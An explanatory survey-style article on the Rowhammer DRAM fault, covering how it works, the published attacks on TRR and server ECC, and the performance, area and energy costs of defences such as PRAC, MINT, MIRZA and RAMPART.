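# The cost of defending deployed computers against Rowhammer, and why few defences are adopted

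## What is Rowhammer, and what does stopping it use up?

Rowhammer is a fault in DRAM, the main memory of computers and graphics processors. DRAM stores bits in long rows of cells. If a program makes the hardware open the same row thousands of times within a few hundredths of a second, bits in the neighbouring rows can flip, even though no program has written to them. *Rowhammer* (Cojocar and Leong, 2026) dates the first failures seen at Intel to 2012. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) made the problem public and reported inducing errors in 110 of 129 memory modules, including all those tested from 2012 and 2013.

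The fault matters for security because computers rely on memory to keep programs apart. On a cloud server that many customers share, one customer can corrupt another's data. Loughlin, Saroiu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Stop! Hammer Time* that a bit flip in the tables that control access to memory can give an attacker control of the whole machine.

*SoK*, a survey by Kim, Baek and colleagues (2025), classifies 48 hardware designs for defending against Rowhammer. Yet Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes current machines with DDR5, the present generation of main memory, as lacking any robust protection. Most defences use up some of a machine's resources even when nobody is attacking it, which explains a good part of the gap between the designs and the protection in use.

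### Cells, rows and refresh

A DRAM cell has a capacitor, which stores a 0 or 1 by being charged or uncharged, and a transistor that acts as its switch. Cells sit in a grid, and a wire called the wordline runs along each row. Raising the wordline's voltage turns on every switch in the row and connects the cells to a row buffer. The row buffer is a strip of amplifiers that reads the charge and immediately writes it back, because reading drains the cells. This step is called an activation. The processor then reads and writes in the row buffer until the memory controller, the part of the processor that sends commands to the DRAM chips, closes the row by lowering the wordline's voltage.

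A grid with its own row buffer is called a bank, and a bank can have only one row open at a time. *MIRZA* (Taneja, Hajiabadi and colleagues, 2026) models a 32-gigabyte DDR5 memory with 64 banks of about 131,000 rows each, or more than eight million rows in total. Speed depends heavily on whether the wanted row is already open. *Per-Row Activation Counting on Real Hardware* (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2025) lists DDR5 timings under which an access to an open row takes 16 nanoseconds inside the DRAM. If a different row is open, the controller has to close it and open the right one before reading, and the access takes 48 nanoseconds.

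Capacitors leak, so their charge has to be restored regularly. In DDR5 the controller sends a refresh command every 3.9 microseconds, and each command recharges a batch of rows, so that every row is recharged within a refresh window of 32 milliseconds. Electrically, refreshing a row and activating it are the same operation. An aggressor row, the one activated too often, therefore refreshes its own data while it damages the data in neighbouring rows, and a defence can protect one of these victim rows by activating it.

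Each time a wordline's voltage swings up and down, some cells in nearby rows lose a little charge, and a cell loses its value if this happens enough times between two refreshes. Kim and colleagues identified this cause in 2014 by showing that opening, reading and closing a row repeatedly produced errors, while opening it once and reading it just as many times produced none. They could only hypothesise about the physics, but one possibility is electromagnetic coupling, in which a voltage swing on one wordline briefly turns the next row's switches partly on. Most victims were immediate neighbours of the aggressor, though the reach, or "blast radius", varies between memory technologies.

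### The threshold, and how quickly an attacker reaches it

The Rowhammer threshold is the smallest number of activations that flips a bit if the victim row is not refreshed in between. A single-sided attack hammers a row on one side of the victim, while a double-sided attack hammers both neighbours. Researchers count double-sided activations per neighbour, so a threshold of 5,000 means 10,000 activations in all. The double-sided count is now the usual one, and "threshold" refers to it unless stated otherwise.

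Published comparisons often mix single-sided and double-sided thresholds. The 2014 threshold of 139,000 is single-sided and the 2020 threshold of 4,800 is double-sided, so comparing them directly gives a 29-fold drop. Taneja and colleagues treat a single-sided threshold as twice the double-sided one, which makes the drop about 14-fold. For recent DDR5 memory, *From Fleet to Lab* (Taneja and Qureshi, 2026) cites measurements between 5,000 and 12,000.

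How many activations can an attacker fit into one refresh window? Two activations of the same bank must lie at least 46 nanoseconds apart. The window has room for about 8,200 refresh commands, each of which occupies the bank for 410 nanoseconds, and that time is lost to the attacker. So the budget per bank is

(32 ms − 8,200 × 410 ns) ÷ 46 ns ≈ 620,000 activations.

Against a threshold of 5,000, the attacker needs 10,000 activations, which take 0.46 milliseconds. In one refresh window, the attacker could push about sixty victim rows in a single bank to the threshold, one after another. Ordinary programs activate rows far less often. In the 24 workloads that Taneja and colleagues simulated, a block of 1,024 rows received an average of 806 activations per window, less than one per row.

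The same arithmetic rules out the crudest remedy, refreshing everything more often, so a defence has to be selective. A full round of refresh commands takes about 3.4 milliseconds. To keep the gap between rounds below 0.46 milliseconds, the memory would have to spend 88% of its time refreshing. Even in 2014, when thresholds were far higher, Kim and colleagues calculated that refreshing often enough to protect one of their weakest modules would take up 11 to 35% of the memory's time.

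### Finding the aggressor, and doing something about it

Most hardware defences combine a tracker, which identifies rows that are being activated too often, with an action that protects the neighbouring rows.

An exact tracker would need a counter for each of those eight million rows. To avoid that, designers can keep a short table of the busiest rows, or pick rows at random and trust that a heavily used row will be picked in time. Taneja and Qureshi give figures for both options at a threshold of 3,000. A table that misses no aggressor needs 416 entries per bank, and the hardware must search all of them at every activation. Random selection needs no table, but it triggers a protective refresh about once in every 150 activations, nearly always for a row that was in no danger. Much of the research literature tries to avoid this trade-off between storage and wasted refreshes.

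Loughlin and colleagues identify three conditions for an attack. A victim row must lie within reach of an aggressor row, the aggressor must be activated more times than its limit within a refresh window, and the victim must not be refreshed in the meantime. A defence can stop the attack by removing any one of these conditions. It can isolate data by placing different owners' rows too far apart to disturb each other, throttle a program that activates a row too fast, or refresh the victims early. Early refresh is by far the most common choice.

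Error correction lets bits flip and then tries to repair them. SECDED, a common error-correcting code (ECC), corrects one flipped bit in a protected block and detects two, but it can handle three incorrectly. In one of the 2014 modules, more than 2,200 blocks of 64 bits had three or more vulnerable cells. Neither isolation nor error correction needs a tracker.

What a defence can do depends largely on where it is located. Only the DRAM chip records the true physical order of its rows, but it has little time for protective refreshes. Existing chips use TRR, a set of undisclosed vendor schemes that fit these refreshes into the time meant for ordinary ones. Treating a single aggressor row takes 280 of the 410 nanoseconds in a refresh command, according to Taneja and colleagues, so chips typically do it only once in every four to eight commands.

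Every activation passes through the memory controller, which makes it a natural place for a tracker. But the controller may not be able to tell which rows are physically adjacent from their addresses, because manufacturers scramble the order of rows inside the chip and replace faulty rows with spares. Newer DDR5 commands therefore split the work between the controller and the chip. With RFM, the controller gives the chip extra time, and the chip selects which rows to refresh. With DRFM, the controller also specifies the aggressor row, and the chip refreshes the rows beside it.

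Operators can install software defences on machines already in use. Software can isolate data, but it has poor information for tracking which rows are activated. Loughlin and colleagues noted in 2021 that Intel's memory controllers could count activations for a whole memory channel but did not report which row received them.

### What a defence uses up

Defences against Rowhammer most visibly use up time. Latency, the wait for a single access, grows when a defence slows the opening or closing of rows, or when a request has to wait for a protective refresh. Bandwidth, the amount of data that memory delivers per second, falls whenever banks stand idle. One form of the DRFM command stops eight banks for 240 nanoseconds even if only one of them contains an aggressor. Programs can also time these stalls, and *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025)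 shows that attackers can use them to pass or extract information.

In their survey, Kim and colleagues treat chip area as the main overhead of tracker-based defences. They say the schemes in commercial chips are weak because vendors, to save area, cut the hardware so far that more elaborate attacks got past it. Other defences use memory capacity instead. Server modules with ECC carry 12.5% more DRAM to hold the check bits, and isolation can require empty guard rows between different owners' data.

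Protective refreshes also use energy. Taneja and colleagues estimate that a random tracker that acts at regular intervals adds 4.1% to refresh power at a threshold of 2,000, and 16.4% at a threshold of 500. Refresh is only part of the power memory uses, so a server's electricity bill would rise by a smaller percentage.

Of everything a Rowhammer defence uses up, validation effort is the hardest to quantify, and academic papers rarely try. Cojocar and Leong describe it from Intel's perspective. Intel's controller-based scheme, pTRR, refreshes likely victim rows, so its effectiveness depends on how accurately it maps the rows. Intel has had to run characterisation studies, check compatibility and agree tighter mapping requirements with memory vendors. Historically, testing memory for a platform did not routinely include Rowhammer resistance. The newer shared mechanisms add more work because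 they are partly optional, differ between devices and cannot all be used together. For example, the DDR5 standard forbids enabling DRFM together with PRAC, an optional feature that keeps an activation counter for every row.

The memory maker pays for extra area in the DRAM chip, the processor maker pays for a tracker in the controller, and the machine's operator bears the slowdown. A defence that looks cheap in total can therefore still be a poor investment for the company that has to build it.

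### Two kinds of slowdown, and two ways to measure them

Benign slowdown is the performance that ordinary programs lose when nobody is attacking. Slowdown under attack is the performance that other programs lose while an attacker deliberately triggers the defence. Averaging the two would be uninformative, because benign slowdown affects every machine all the time, while slowdown under attack occurs only where hostile code is running. One defence can also have less benign slowdown than another but more slowdown under attack, as simulations by Taneja and colleagues show for a threshold of 1,000.

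| Defence | Average benign slowdown | Worst slowdown under attack |
|---|---|---|
| PRAC | 6.5% | 1.1 times |
| MINT with RFM | 5.81% | 1.2 times |
| MIRZA | 0.36% | 1.8 times |

PRAC's counters slow every row closing, even when there is no attack, but rarely trigger a pause. MINT also takes up memory time steadily, because it picks one activation at random in each short interval and refreshes that row's neighbours. MIRZA does nothing in a region of memory until that region's activation count gets high, so it barely slows ordinary programs. But an attacker can push one region over the limit and keep it there, and every resulting pause stops the entire memory channel. A slowdown of 1.8 times leaves other programs with about 56% of their normal memory throughput. The MIRZA paper argues that this is tolerable because an attacker can do similar harm by crowding the memory with conflicting requests.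 That argument is reasonable for a machine that already accepts such interference, but weaker for an operator who has promised customers steady performance.

The percentages in the table come from a simulator, as do most figures in this field, because designers want to evaluate hardware that does not exist yet. Kim and colleagues instead estimated PRAC's effect on real Intel desktop processors by setting the memory timings to the values PRAC would impose and running 23 standard benchmark programs. The average performance loss was 1.06% and the worst was 3.28%, whereas an earlier simulation had reported 9.7% and 13.4%. Part of the difference came from an error in the simulation, which applied the timings that PRAC lengthens but not the ones it shortens. Correcting this reduced the simulated average from 9.7% to 5.8%.

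Most of the remaining gap seems to come from the choice of machine and programs. Taneja and colleagues note that the desktop test had 8 megabytes of cache per core and two memory channels for eight cores, while their simulated system had 2 megabytes and one channel. Their simulation also left out programs that seldom use main memory. When they changed it to match the desktop, PRAC's slowdown fell from 6.5% to 2.39%. The slowdown also varied by program in the measurements. Programs that rarely needed a row other than the open one slowed by 0.06%, and those that needed one most often slowed by 2.25%.

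So the 1% is good evidence about a desktop with spare cache, and the 6.5% is an estimate for a busy server. The desktop test also covered only the timings, because its memory had no PRAC counters and could not trigger pauses. Kim and colleagues could not repeat the test on a server because the Intel Xeon machines available to them did not allow the necessary timing changes.

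## What protection do computers in use already have?

PRAC, MINT and MIRZA are mostly plans for future machines. Computers in use today rely on lower-overhead protections: TRR inside the memory chips, a related scheme in some Intel memory controllers, error correction inside DDR5 chips, and a second layer of error correction in servers. An operator can also raise the refresh rate. Most of these protections use time or storage that a machine already sets aside for reliability, which made them easy to adopt but limits how much they can do.

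### How TRR borrows refresh time

TRR became common with DDR4, the generation of main memory before DDR5. A DDR4 controller sends a refresh command every 7.8 microseconds, and the chip must recharge every row within 64 milliseconds. While carrying out some of these commands, the chip also uses TRR to refresh the neighbours of rows that the TRR tracker has recorded.

Researchers have had to infer the vendors' tracking rules by experiment. In *ECC.fail*, Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 30 DDR4 server modules from SK hynix, a South Korean memory maker. They connected the modules to a programmable controller and measured how long certain rows kept their data without a refresh. Then they hammered the neighbours of those rows and sent a single refresh command. If a row kept its data longer than the time they had measured, it must have received a protective refresh.

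The modules contained three versions of TRR. In every version, each bank's tracker picked rows by sampling and held only one at a time, and the chip acted on that row in every second or fourth refresh command. About 168 activations of a bank fit between two DDR4 refresh commands, so roughly 1.4 million fit in a 64-millisecond window. In the weakest modules, bits flipped after an average of 18,000 activations, so an attacker could bring about 75 rows to that level in one window. To catch them all, a tracker would need dozens of entries per bank instead of one.

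TRR appeals to memory makers because it needs no new command, no change to the processor and no agreement with another company. It works within the refresh time that every machine already sets aside, so it does not slow benchmarks down, and a tracker with one entry takes up hardly any chip area. But because it uses so little area and time, TRR can track only a few rows and has few chances to act on them.

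### How attackers got past TRR in DDR4

*TRRespass* (2020) was the first systematic demonstration that TRR can be bypassed. It reports that many practitioners believed TRR had ended Rowhammer on DDR4. Its attack caused bit flips in 13 of 42 DDR4 modules, including some from each of the three major makers, Samsung, Micron and SK hynix. The attack used more aggressor rows than the trackers could handle, as many as 19 in some cases.

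A year later, *Uncovering In-DRAM RowHammer Protection Mechanisms* (2021) introduced the measuring technique that Kamadan and colleagues later used. Its researchers used their knowledge of how each vendor's tracker chose rows to circumvent TRR in 45 modules from the same three makers.

Blacksmith, a program published in 2022, made that knowledge unnecessary by automatically trying irregular activation patterns until one gets past the tracker. *System-level Evaluation of Advanced Rowhammer Attacks on Deployed Mitigations* (Jattke, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, reports success on all 40 DDR4 modules tested, within 12 hours each, and on 16 of 19 samples of a low-power variant for mobile devices. Each of the 40 modules carried configuration data declaring that its rows could withstand an unlimited number of activations, so a buyer could not have used that field to judge whether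 a module was vulnerable.

Each protective refresh is itself an activation, so repeatedly refreshing an aggressor's neighbour disturbs the row beyond it. The Half-Double attack exploits this. Most of the SK hynix modules that Kamadan and colleagues tested therefore also refresh rows two places away from the aggressor, though much less often than the nearest ones. These extra refreshes take up some of the little time TRR has.

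Better tracking can still prevent bit flips. When Kamadan and colleagues moved their 30 modules from the programmable controller to a real Intel server, with error correction turned off, 24 of them produced bit flips. The six that did not had the weakest cells. On the controller, their bits had flipped after about 18,000 to 19,000 activations, compared with 28,000 to 66,000 for the others. All six used the third version of TRR, whose sampling did not favour particular positions in the stream of activations. Six modules are a small sample, but the result suggests that the tracker mattered more than the cells.

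### Phoenix and the improved TRR in DDR5

DDR5 looked much safer at first. In 2024, Zenhammer, another automated attack covered in Jattke's thesis, flipped bits in only one of ten DDR5 modules. Better TRR seems a likelier reason than stronger cells. Jattke and a colleague blocked refresh commands to one Samsung and one Micron DDR5 module, which also disabled TRR, and saw the first flips after 16,000 single-sided activations. They describe this as the same order of magnitude as in DDR4.

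In *Phoenix*, Meyer, Jattke and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation on DDR5 memory from SK hynix. Earlier attack programs relied on the tracker repeating its sampling routine within 16 refresh intervals. The team analysed two modules and found that the routine repeated only after 128 intervals in one and 2,608 in the other. During certain intervals, though, the tracker missed a large share of the activations.

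An attack that uses these gaps has to stay aligned with thousands of refresh commands, and missing a single one exposes it to the tracker. Phoenix detects missed refreshes and realigns itself. It caused bit flips in all 15 desktop modules tested, which SK hynix had made between late 2021 and late 2024. The underlying patterns also worked on all ten server modules in tests with a programmable controller. On an AMD desktop with default settings, Phoenix used the flips to gain full control of the operating system. The fastest run took 109 seconds and, according to Jattke, ten successful runs averaged a little over five minutes.

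The improved TRR made attacks harder, but mostly harder to develop. Jattke estimates that the work took two person-years, half of it spent debugging the test equipment. Reusing that work takes little effort, because each of the 15 modules was vulnerable to one of just two patterns. The team did not study DDR5 from Samsung or Micron in the same way. Jattke expects an analysis of either to take about as long, and SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* reports that the researchers warned against treating those modules as protected.

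TRR may also delay ordinary refreshes. In one of the analysed designs, refreshing every row once took about 11,000 commands, whereas the standard allows for 8,192. At one command every 3.9 microseconds, some rows go 43 milliseconds between refreshes instead of 32, which gives an attacker a third more time. One possible explanation is that the chip uses some refresh commands for TRR, leaving fewer for ordinary refreshes.

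### The price of refreshing three times as often

Owners cannot replace the TRR in modules they have already bought, but they can often change the refresh rate in the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. The Phoenix team found that tripling the rate stopped their attack. Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* reports that this shortens the interval between refreshes to about 1.3 microseconds and slows SPEC CPU2017, a standard set of processor benchmarks, by 8.4%.

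Most of that cost comes from memory being unavailable more of the time. With the 410-nanosecond refresh command from the DDR5 model in the previous section, the share of time that refresh takes is

410 ÷ 3,900 ≈ 10.5% at the normal rate, and

410 ÷ 1,300 ≈ 31.5% at the tripled rate.

Smaller memory chips spend less time on each refresh command, but tripling the refresh rate still triples the share of time they spend refreshing. In this example, the time left for reading and writing falls from 89.5% to 68.5%, a loss of almost a quarter. The benchmarks slowed by much less because programs get much of their data from the processor's caches and do not use memory constantly. A program limited by memory bandwidth would probably slow by more than 8.4%. Tripling the rate also roughly triples the energy used for refresh.

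Tripling the refresh rate stops Phoenix because the attack has to use many of its activations to stay hidden. Faster refresh alone cannot stop Rowhammer, as the arithmetic in the previous section showed. The shortened refresh window lasts 10.7 milliseconds and still has room for about 159,000 activations per bank, far more than the 10,000 that a double-sided threshold of 5,000 implies. But Jattke estimates that one version of Phoenix needs at least 38 activations in every refresh interval to flip a typical vulnerable bit in time. A normal interval has room for about 76, while the shortened one has room for about 19.

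The remedy therefore depends on TRR still working against simpler attacks, and a more efficient way of avoiding the tracker could defeat it. AMD released BIOS updates for desktop and laptop machines in response to Phoenix, but the researchers had not been able to verify how well the updates worked by the time of publication. For an operator, an 8.4% slowdown is large for a stopgap. It exceeds the 6.5% slowdown simulated for PRAC on a busy server, although the two figures come from different machines and programs.

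### The commands that processors do not send

The DDR5 standard has included a way to give TRR more time since its first version in 2020. A module can specify how many activations a bank may receive before the chip needs an RFM command, and the memory controller is supposed to count them and send the command when it is due. Many of the modules examined in *McSee* (Jattke, Marazzi and colleagues, 2025) specified 80 activations.

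The same team at ETH Zurich checked whether processors send RFM commands. They placed a circuit board between the processor and the memory module, connected it to a fast oscilloscope, and decoded the commands sent during Rowhammer attacks. They tested three desktop processors: an Intel Alder Lake from 2021, an Intel Raptor Lake from 2022, and an AMD Zen 4 from 2022. None of them sent an RFM command, even to a module whose configuration data marked RFM as required.

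The number of modules that need the command is less certain. The abstract of the *McSee* paper gives it as a third of the 29 tested, but the team's conference slides list only one. The finding also covers only three desktop processors from the first years of DDR5, so it may not hold for servers or later models. On desktops like those tested, RFM is part of the standard but provides no protection in practice.

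### Intel's pseudo-TRR

To the team's surprise, the oscilloscope also showed that Raptor Lake's memory controller occasionally activated rows beside the aggressor, although no program had requested them. This behaviour matched pseudo-TRR (pTRR), which Intel introduced in its Ivy Bridge generation of Xeon server processors, according to *Nethammer* (2018).

Jattke and colleagues measured how often this happens by hammering two rows for 8,192 activations and repeating the test 512 times. The number of extra activations varied as it would if every ordinary activation had a fixed 0.091% chance of triggering a protective refresh, or about one refresh per 1,100 activations. That rate adds a fraction of a percent to memory traffic.

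At that rate, pTRR is weak when used alone. An attacker succeeds if a victim row receives enough activations without a single protective refresh in between. For a row that needs 13,200 activations, the chance of this in one attempt is

(1 − 0.00091)^13,200 ≈ 6 in a million.

An hour contains about 112,500 refresh windows, so an attacker who makes one attempt per window has an even chance of success within the hour. This agrees with the team's own estimates of an hour for a threshold of 13,200, a day for 16,700 and a week for 18,800. The protection weakens quickly as cells get more sensitive. The same formula gives about three minutes for 10,000 activations, which is the total for a double-sided attack at a threshold of 5,000. Intel could make the refreshes more frequent. At a threshold of 3,000, random selection would need to pick one in about 150 activations, but the refreshes would then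 use roughly seven times as much memory traffic.

These estimates leave out TRR, which an attacker on such a machine would also have to avoid. In his thesis, Jattke says he knows of no attack that gets past both protections. pTRR therefore gives Intel machines an advantage over the AMD desktop on which Phoenix succeeded, but it may not be switched on in all of them. *ρHammer* (2025) reports 2,291 bit flips per minute on Raptor Lake. It notes that pTRR is a BIOS option on these machines and advises owners to enable it.

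### How error correction works, and when it misleads

A block of only four data bits, called a, b, c and d, is enough to show how SECDED works. Suppose they hold 1, 0, 1 and 1. The memory controller adds three check bits, each chosen so that its group contains an even number of ones:

- p covers a, b and d, so p = 0
- q covers a, c and d, so q = 1
- r covers b, c and d, so r = 0

A fourth check bit, s, makes the number of ones in the whole word even, so s = 0. When the controller reads the word back, it repeats the four checks. The pattern of passes and failures determines what it does next.

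| Bits that flipped | Group checks that fail | Whole-word check | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | p and q | fails | corrects a |
| a and b | q and r | passes | reports an error it cannot correct |
| a, b and c | none | fails | assumes s flipped, and returns 0101 as correct |
| a, b, c and s | none | passes | returns 0101 and reports no error |

If one bit flips and the checks for groups p and q fail but the check for r passes, the controller corrects a, the only bit in p and q but not in r. With two flips, the group checks show an error, but the whole-word check passes because the number of flips is even, so the controller does not try to correct a bit. With three flips, the controller can treat the damage as a single, correctable error. It takes at least four flips to turn one valid word into another, which passes every check, so engineers say that the code has a distance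 of four.

Larger blocks need fewer check bits per data bit. Seven group checks can pass or fail in 128 combinations, enough to identify any single flipped bit among 64 data bits and the seven check bits. Adding the whole-word check gives eight check bits for 64 data bits, the 12.5% overhead of an ordinary ECC server module.

Random faults, such as those from cosmic rays, seldom flip several bits in the same small block, so SECDED handles them well. But an attacker can choose a row with several weak cells close together and hammer it repeatedly.

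### Error correction inside DDR5 chips

DDR5 chips have their own error-correcting code, called on-die ECC. It corrects one flipped bit in each 128-bit block as the chip sends out the data. By the same counting argument, such a code needs at least eight check bits per block, or 6.25% extra storage.

Memory makers added on-die ECC to cope with faulty cells, and any protection it gives against Rowhammer is a by-product. As cells shrink, more of them are faulty from the start. Kamadan and colleagues explain that on-die ECC lets a maker sell chips that would otherwise fail testing. This higher yield recovers some of the cost of on-die ECC, which helps to explain why it spread so quickly while optional security features did not.

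On-die ECC gives some protection against Rowhammer. It corrects a single flip in a block before the data reaches the processor, and it makes an attack's success depend more on the data stored around the target. But it can't correct two flips in the same block, and Phoenix worked on chips with on-die ECC enabled, which shows that an attacker can produce enough flips to get past it. The memory controller also can't detect the corrections, so an operator gets no warning from the single flips that an attack would cause along the way.

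*RAMPART* (Woo, Elsasser and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the memory technology company Rambus, points out that errors can also accumulate. On-die ECC corrects the data it sends out, but the wrong bit may remain in the cell, and a second bit may flip later. DDR5 chips can prevent errors from accumulating by periodically reading through their rows and writing back corrected data.

### Error correction in servers, and ECC.fail

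Server ECC adds further protection. The controller reads the check bits over extra wires alongside the data, so the main drawback is the extra memory required rather than lost speed. Many servers also have single-device data correction (SDDC), a stronger feature that can reconstruct the data if an entire memory chip fails.

Operators have long regarded ECC as a practical barrier to Rowhammer. Researchers had already defeated it on servers with DDR3, the generation before DDR4, but those machines had no TRR. Kamadan and colleagues were the first to show a complete attack on DDR4 servers with ECC and TRR active. Their servers had Intel Skylake and Cascade Lake processors, SK hynix memory and default BIOS settings.

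They recorded the signals between processor and memory and found that Intel's code has a distance of four, like the small example above. Yet it can correct a word wrongly after only two flips, where plain SECDED would report an error. The likely reason is SDDC, whose protection against broken chips can weaken protection against deliberate flips. To rebuild the output of a failed chip, the controller must correct errors of more than one bit. In a code with distance four, a damaged word that is two flips away from the original can also be two flips away from a different valid word, so a controller that tries to repair it may choose the wrong one.

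These servers crash when they detect an error they cannot correct, so many failed attacks cause outages. The team found a way to look for usable bit flips without causing a crash, and needed about 2.5 hours to produce a flip that software could see. They then corrupted a cryptographic key in the server's memory, and the server accepted signatures that the original key's owner had not made. Intel and the motherboard's maker, ASRock, both considered the findings out of scope.

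ECC still made the attack slower and riskier, and the result covers only one memory maker and two older processor generations. There is even less evidence for DDR5 servers. Tom's Hardware wrote that neither server ECC nor on-die ECC helps against Phoenix, but Jattke lists the effect of server ECC as an open research question. The ten DDR5 server modules produced bit flips on a programmable test board, which does not establish that Rowhammer can defeat a server that checks its data.

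### Two ways to strengthen server ECC

Attacks on ECC depend on predicting which combinations of flips the code will accept or miscorrect. Intel responded with cryptographic ECC, which is meant to make that prediction impossible. Cojocar and Leong describe it as a nonlinear, secret-keyed transformation that the processor applies to data before storing it and reverses after reading it. Intel servers already scrambled stored data to avoid electrical noise on the memory wires. However, Kamadan and colleagues found the same scrambling pattern after every restart and even on different machines, so the scrambling kept nothing secret from an attacker.

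Google judges that memory encryption without a cryptographic integrity check offers no valuable defence against Rowhammer, because encryption alone does not reveal that somebody has changed the data. Cryptographic ECC combines a secret key with error checking. It can still detect errors and needs no cooperation from the memory maker. Cojocar and Leong name added complexity as its drawback, but they give no figures for its effect on latency or chip area, or for how often it would miss an attack. Until Intel or independent testers publish such figures, its cost and strength will remain hard to compare with those of other defences.

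RAMPART, by Woo and colleagues, proposes changing where the flips land. The memory chips that serve one request normally arrange their rows in the same order, so hammering one row damages the same neighbouring address in several chips, which is more than SDDC can repair. RAMPART would give each chip a different order. Address 1 might lie next to address 0 in the first chip, but in row 2 of the second chip and row 4 of the third. An attack would still flip bits in every chip, but at different addresses, so any one read would contain errors from only one chip. SDDC could correct those errors however many bits had flipped. To destroy data permanently, an attacker would have to succeed again in another chip before the machine had repaired the first errors.

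The rearrangement happens once, during manufacturing or start-up, and Woo and colleagues expect it to add no delay or chip area. In their models, RAMPART and a modified form of protective refresh together cut the probability of corrupted data after a year of continuous attacks by four to 17 orders of magnitude. They say that rows the manufacturer has replaced with spares may not fit the scheme, unless the chip has enough unused spares to shield them.

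RAMPART's more visible cost is the extra chips needed for SDDC, which can repair the loss of a whole chip. A DDR4 server module could provide SDDC with two extra chips for every 16 that held data, an overhead of 12.5%. DDR5 splits the module into narrower channels, so two extra chips serve only eight data chips and the overhead rises to 25%. To save money, some buyers choose DDR5 modules with only one extra chip for every eight, which cannot provide SDDC. RAMPART would therefore require memory makers to change the row order in their chips and server operators to buy the more expensive modules.

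## What does counting every row activation cost?

TRR fails because each tracker can hold only a few rows. Per-Row Activation Counting (PRAC) avoids that limit by giving every row in the chip its own counter. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, added it to DDR5 in April 2024 as an optional feature. The counters take up little room, but updating them takes time, even when no one is attacking. Estimates of the average slowdown for ordinary programs range from about 1% to 10%.

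### How PRAC counts and refreshes

A chip with PRAC has extra cells in each row that hold a count. When the memory controller closes a row, the chip reads the count, adds one and writes it back, and only then lowers the wordline. This read-modify-write step makes closing a row slower, so the DDR5 standard has a second set of timings for memory that uses PRAC. Vittal, Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *MoPAC*, list them for a fast grade of DDR5:

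| Step | Standard timing | PRAC timing |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a row | 14 ns | 36 ns |
| Minimum time a row stays open before closing starts | 32 ns | 16 ns |
| Minimum time between two activations of a bank | 46 ns | 52 ns |

*Chronus* (Canpolat, Yağlıkçı and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the minimum open time is shorter because the row stays open anyway while the chip updates its counter.

Counting identifies the aggressor row, but the chip still needs time to refresh the victim rows. It gets this time through a procedure called Alert Back-Off. When a row's count reaches a set limit, the chip sends an alert to the memory controller. The controller may continue normal traffic for 180 nanoseconds, but must then stop and send one, two or four RFM commands, depending on the configuration. According to *Loaded Dice* (2026), each command stalls the whole channel for 350 nanoseconds while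 the chip refreshes victim rows. The chip cannot send another alert until it has received a few more activations.

An attacker can still activate the aggressor row about three times during the 180 nanoseconds of normal traffic, so the limit must be somewhat lower than the Rowhammer threshold. For a threshold of 1,000, Vittal and colleagues use a limit of 975.

### From Panopticon to the DDR5 standard

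The 2014 paper that revealed Rowhammer already discussed a counter for every row. In 2021, researchers at Microsoft developed the idea into a design called Panopticon, which put the counters in a separate block of the memory chip and used an existing alert pin to obtain time for refreshes. JEDEC's 2024 version kept the alert but put each counter in the row whose activations it counts.

Exact counts protect memory only if the chip acts on them quickly. A bank has too many counters to search during an alert, so the chip needs a short list of rows to treat next. Panopticon used an eight-entry, first-come, first-served queue. Later work on a design called MOAT showed that an attacker could exploit this order to activate a row almost eight times as often as the intended limit.

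MOAT instead tracks the row with the highest count in each bank, and a related design, QPRAC, uses a priority queue. *Loaded Dice* describes both as robust even at thresholds below 100. The standard provides the counters and the alert, but security depends on how the memory maker implements them, so two modules that both support PRAC could offer different protection.

PRAC adds few cells, but it also requires substantial engineering. Vittal and colleagues call PRAC one of the biggest changes to DRAM array design in decades, and Alert Back-Off one of the biggest changes to the memory interface in that time. Memory chips normally only carry out the controller's commands, but an alert lets the chip interrupt the controller. The memory maker and the processor maker must therefore both do new design and testing work before a customer can use PRAC.

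### Why every program pays for the counters

The chip updates a row's counter every time it closes the row, even if the count is far below the limit. How much this delays a program depends on the state of the bank when a request arrives.

Suppose one row has been open for a while and the program needs data from another row in the same bank. With standard timings, the bank takes 14 nanoseconds to close the old row, 14 to open the new one and 12 to read it, or 40 in all. With PRAC, closing takes 36 nanoseconds and the total rises to 62, an increase of 55%.

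If requests for different rows arrive back to back, the shorter minimum open time makes up for most of the slower closing. The bank can then open a new row every 52 nanoseconds instead of every 46, so the interval is 13% longer. This delay does not occur if the wanted row is already open, or if the bank finished closing the previous row before the request arrived.

The slowdown therefore varies widely between programs. In simulations by Vittal and colleagues, a set of programs that read through memory in order slowed by about 1%, because most of their reads were from rows that were already open. The worst-affected program slowed by 18%.

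Almost none of this loss comes from protective refreshes. Taneja and Qureshi counted activations of the busiest row in each of 22 workloads, and the highest count was 312 in a refresh window. Taneja and colleagues found that at thresholds of 500 or more, PRAC triggered a protective refresh less than once per million activations.

This means that how much PRAC slows benign programs depends unusually little on the threshold. Vittal and colleagues measured the same 10% average slowdown at thresholds of 4,000, 500 and 100, and 13% at 50. At today's thresholds of several thousand, an operator would therefore see nearly the same slowdown as with much weaker memory. If thresholds fell, that slowdown would stay roughly constant, while the overhead of defences that refresh at regular intervals would rise.

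### Why published slowdowns range from 6.5% to 10%

Four teams have simulated PRAC on machines with similar memory and reached different averages.

| Study | Simulator | Processor cores and shared cache | Workloads | Average slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vittal and colleagues | DRAMSim3 | 8 cores, 8 MB | 23, mostly memory-heavy | 10% |
| Canpolat and colleagues | Ramulator 2.0 | 4 cores, 8 MB | 60 mixes of light, medium and heavy programs | 9.7% |
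| Taneja and Qureshi | DRAMSim3 | 8 cores, 16 MB | 22, mostly memory-heavy | 8.4% |
| Taneja and colleagues | DRAMSim3 | 8 cores, 16 MB | 24, mostly memory-heavy | 6.5% |

The 9.7% figure is the easiest to explain, because correcting the timing error that Kim and colleagues found in the simulation lowers it to 5.8%.

The 10% figure comes from a machine with half as much cache per core as the one that gave 6.5%, so its programs probably used main memory more often. Vittal and colleagues also assumed that PRAC adds two nanoseconds to opening a row, while Taneja and colleagues assumed no change.

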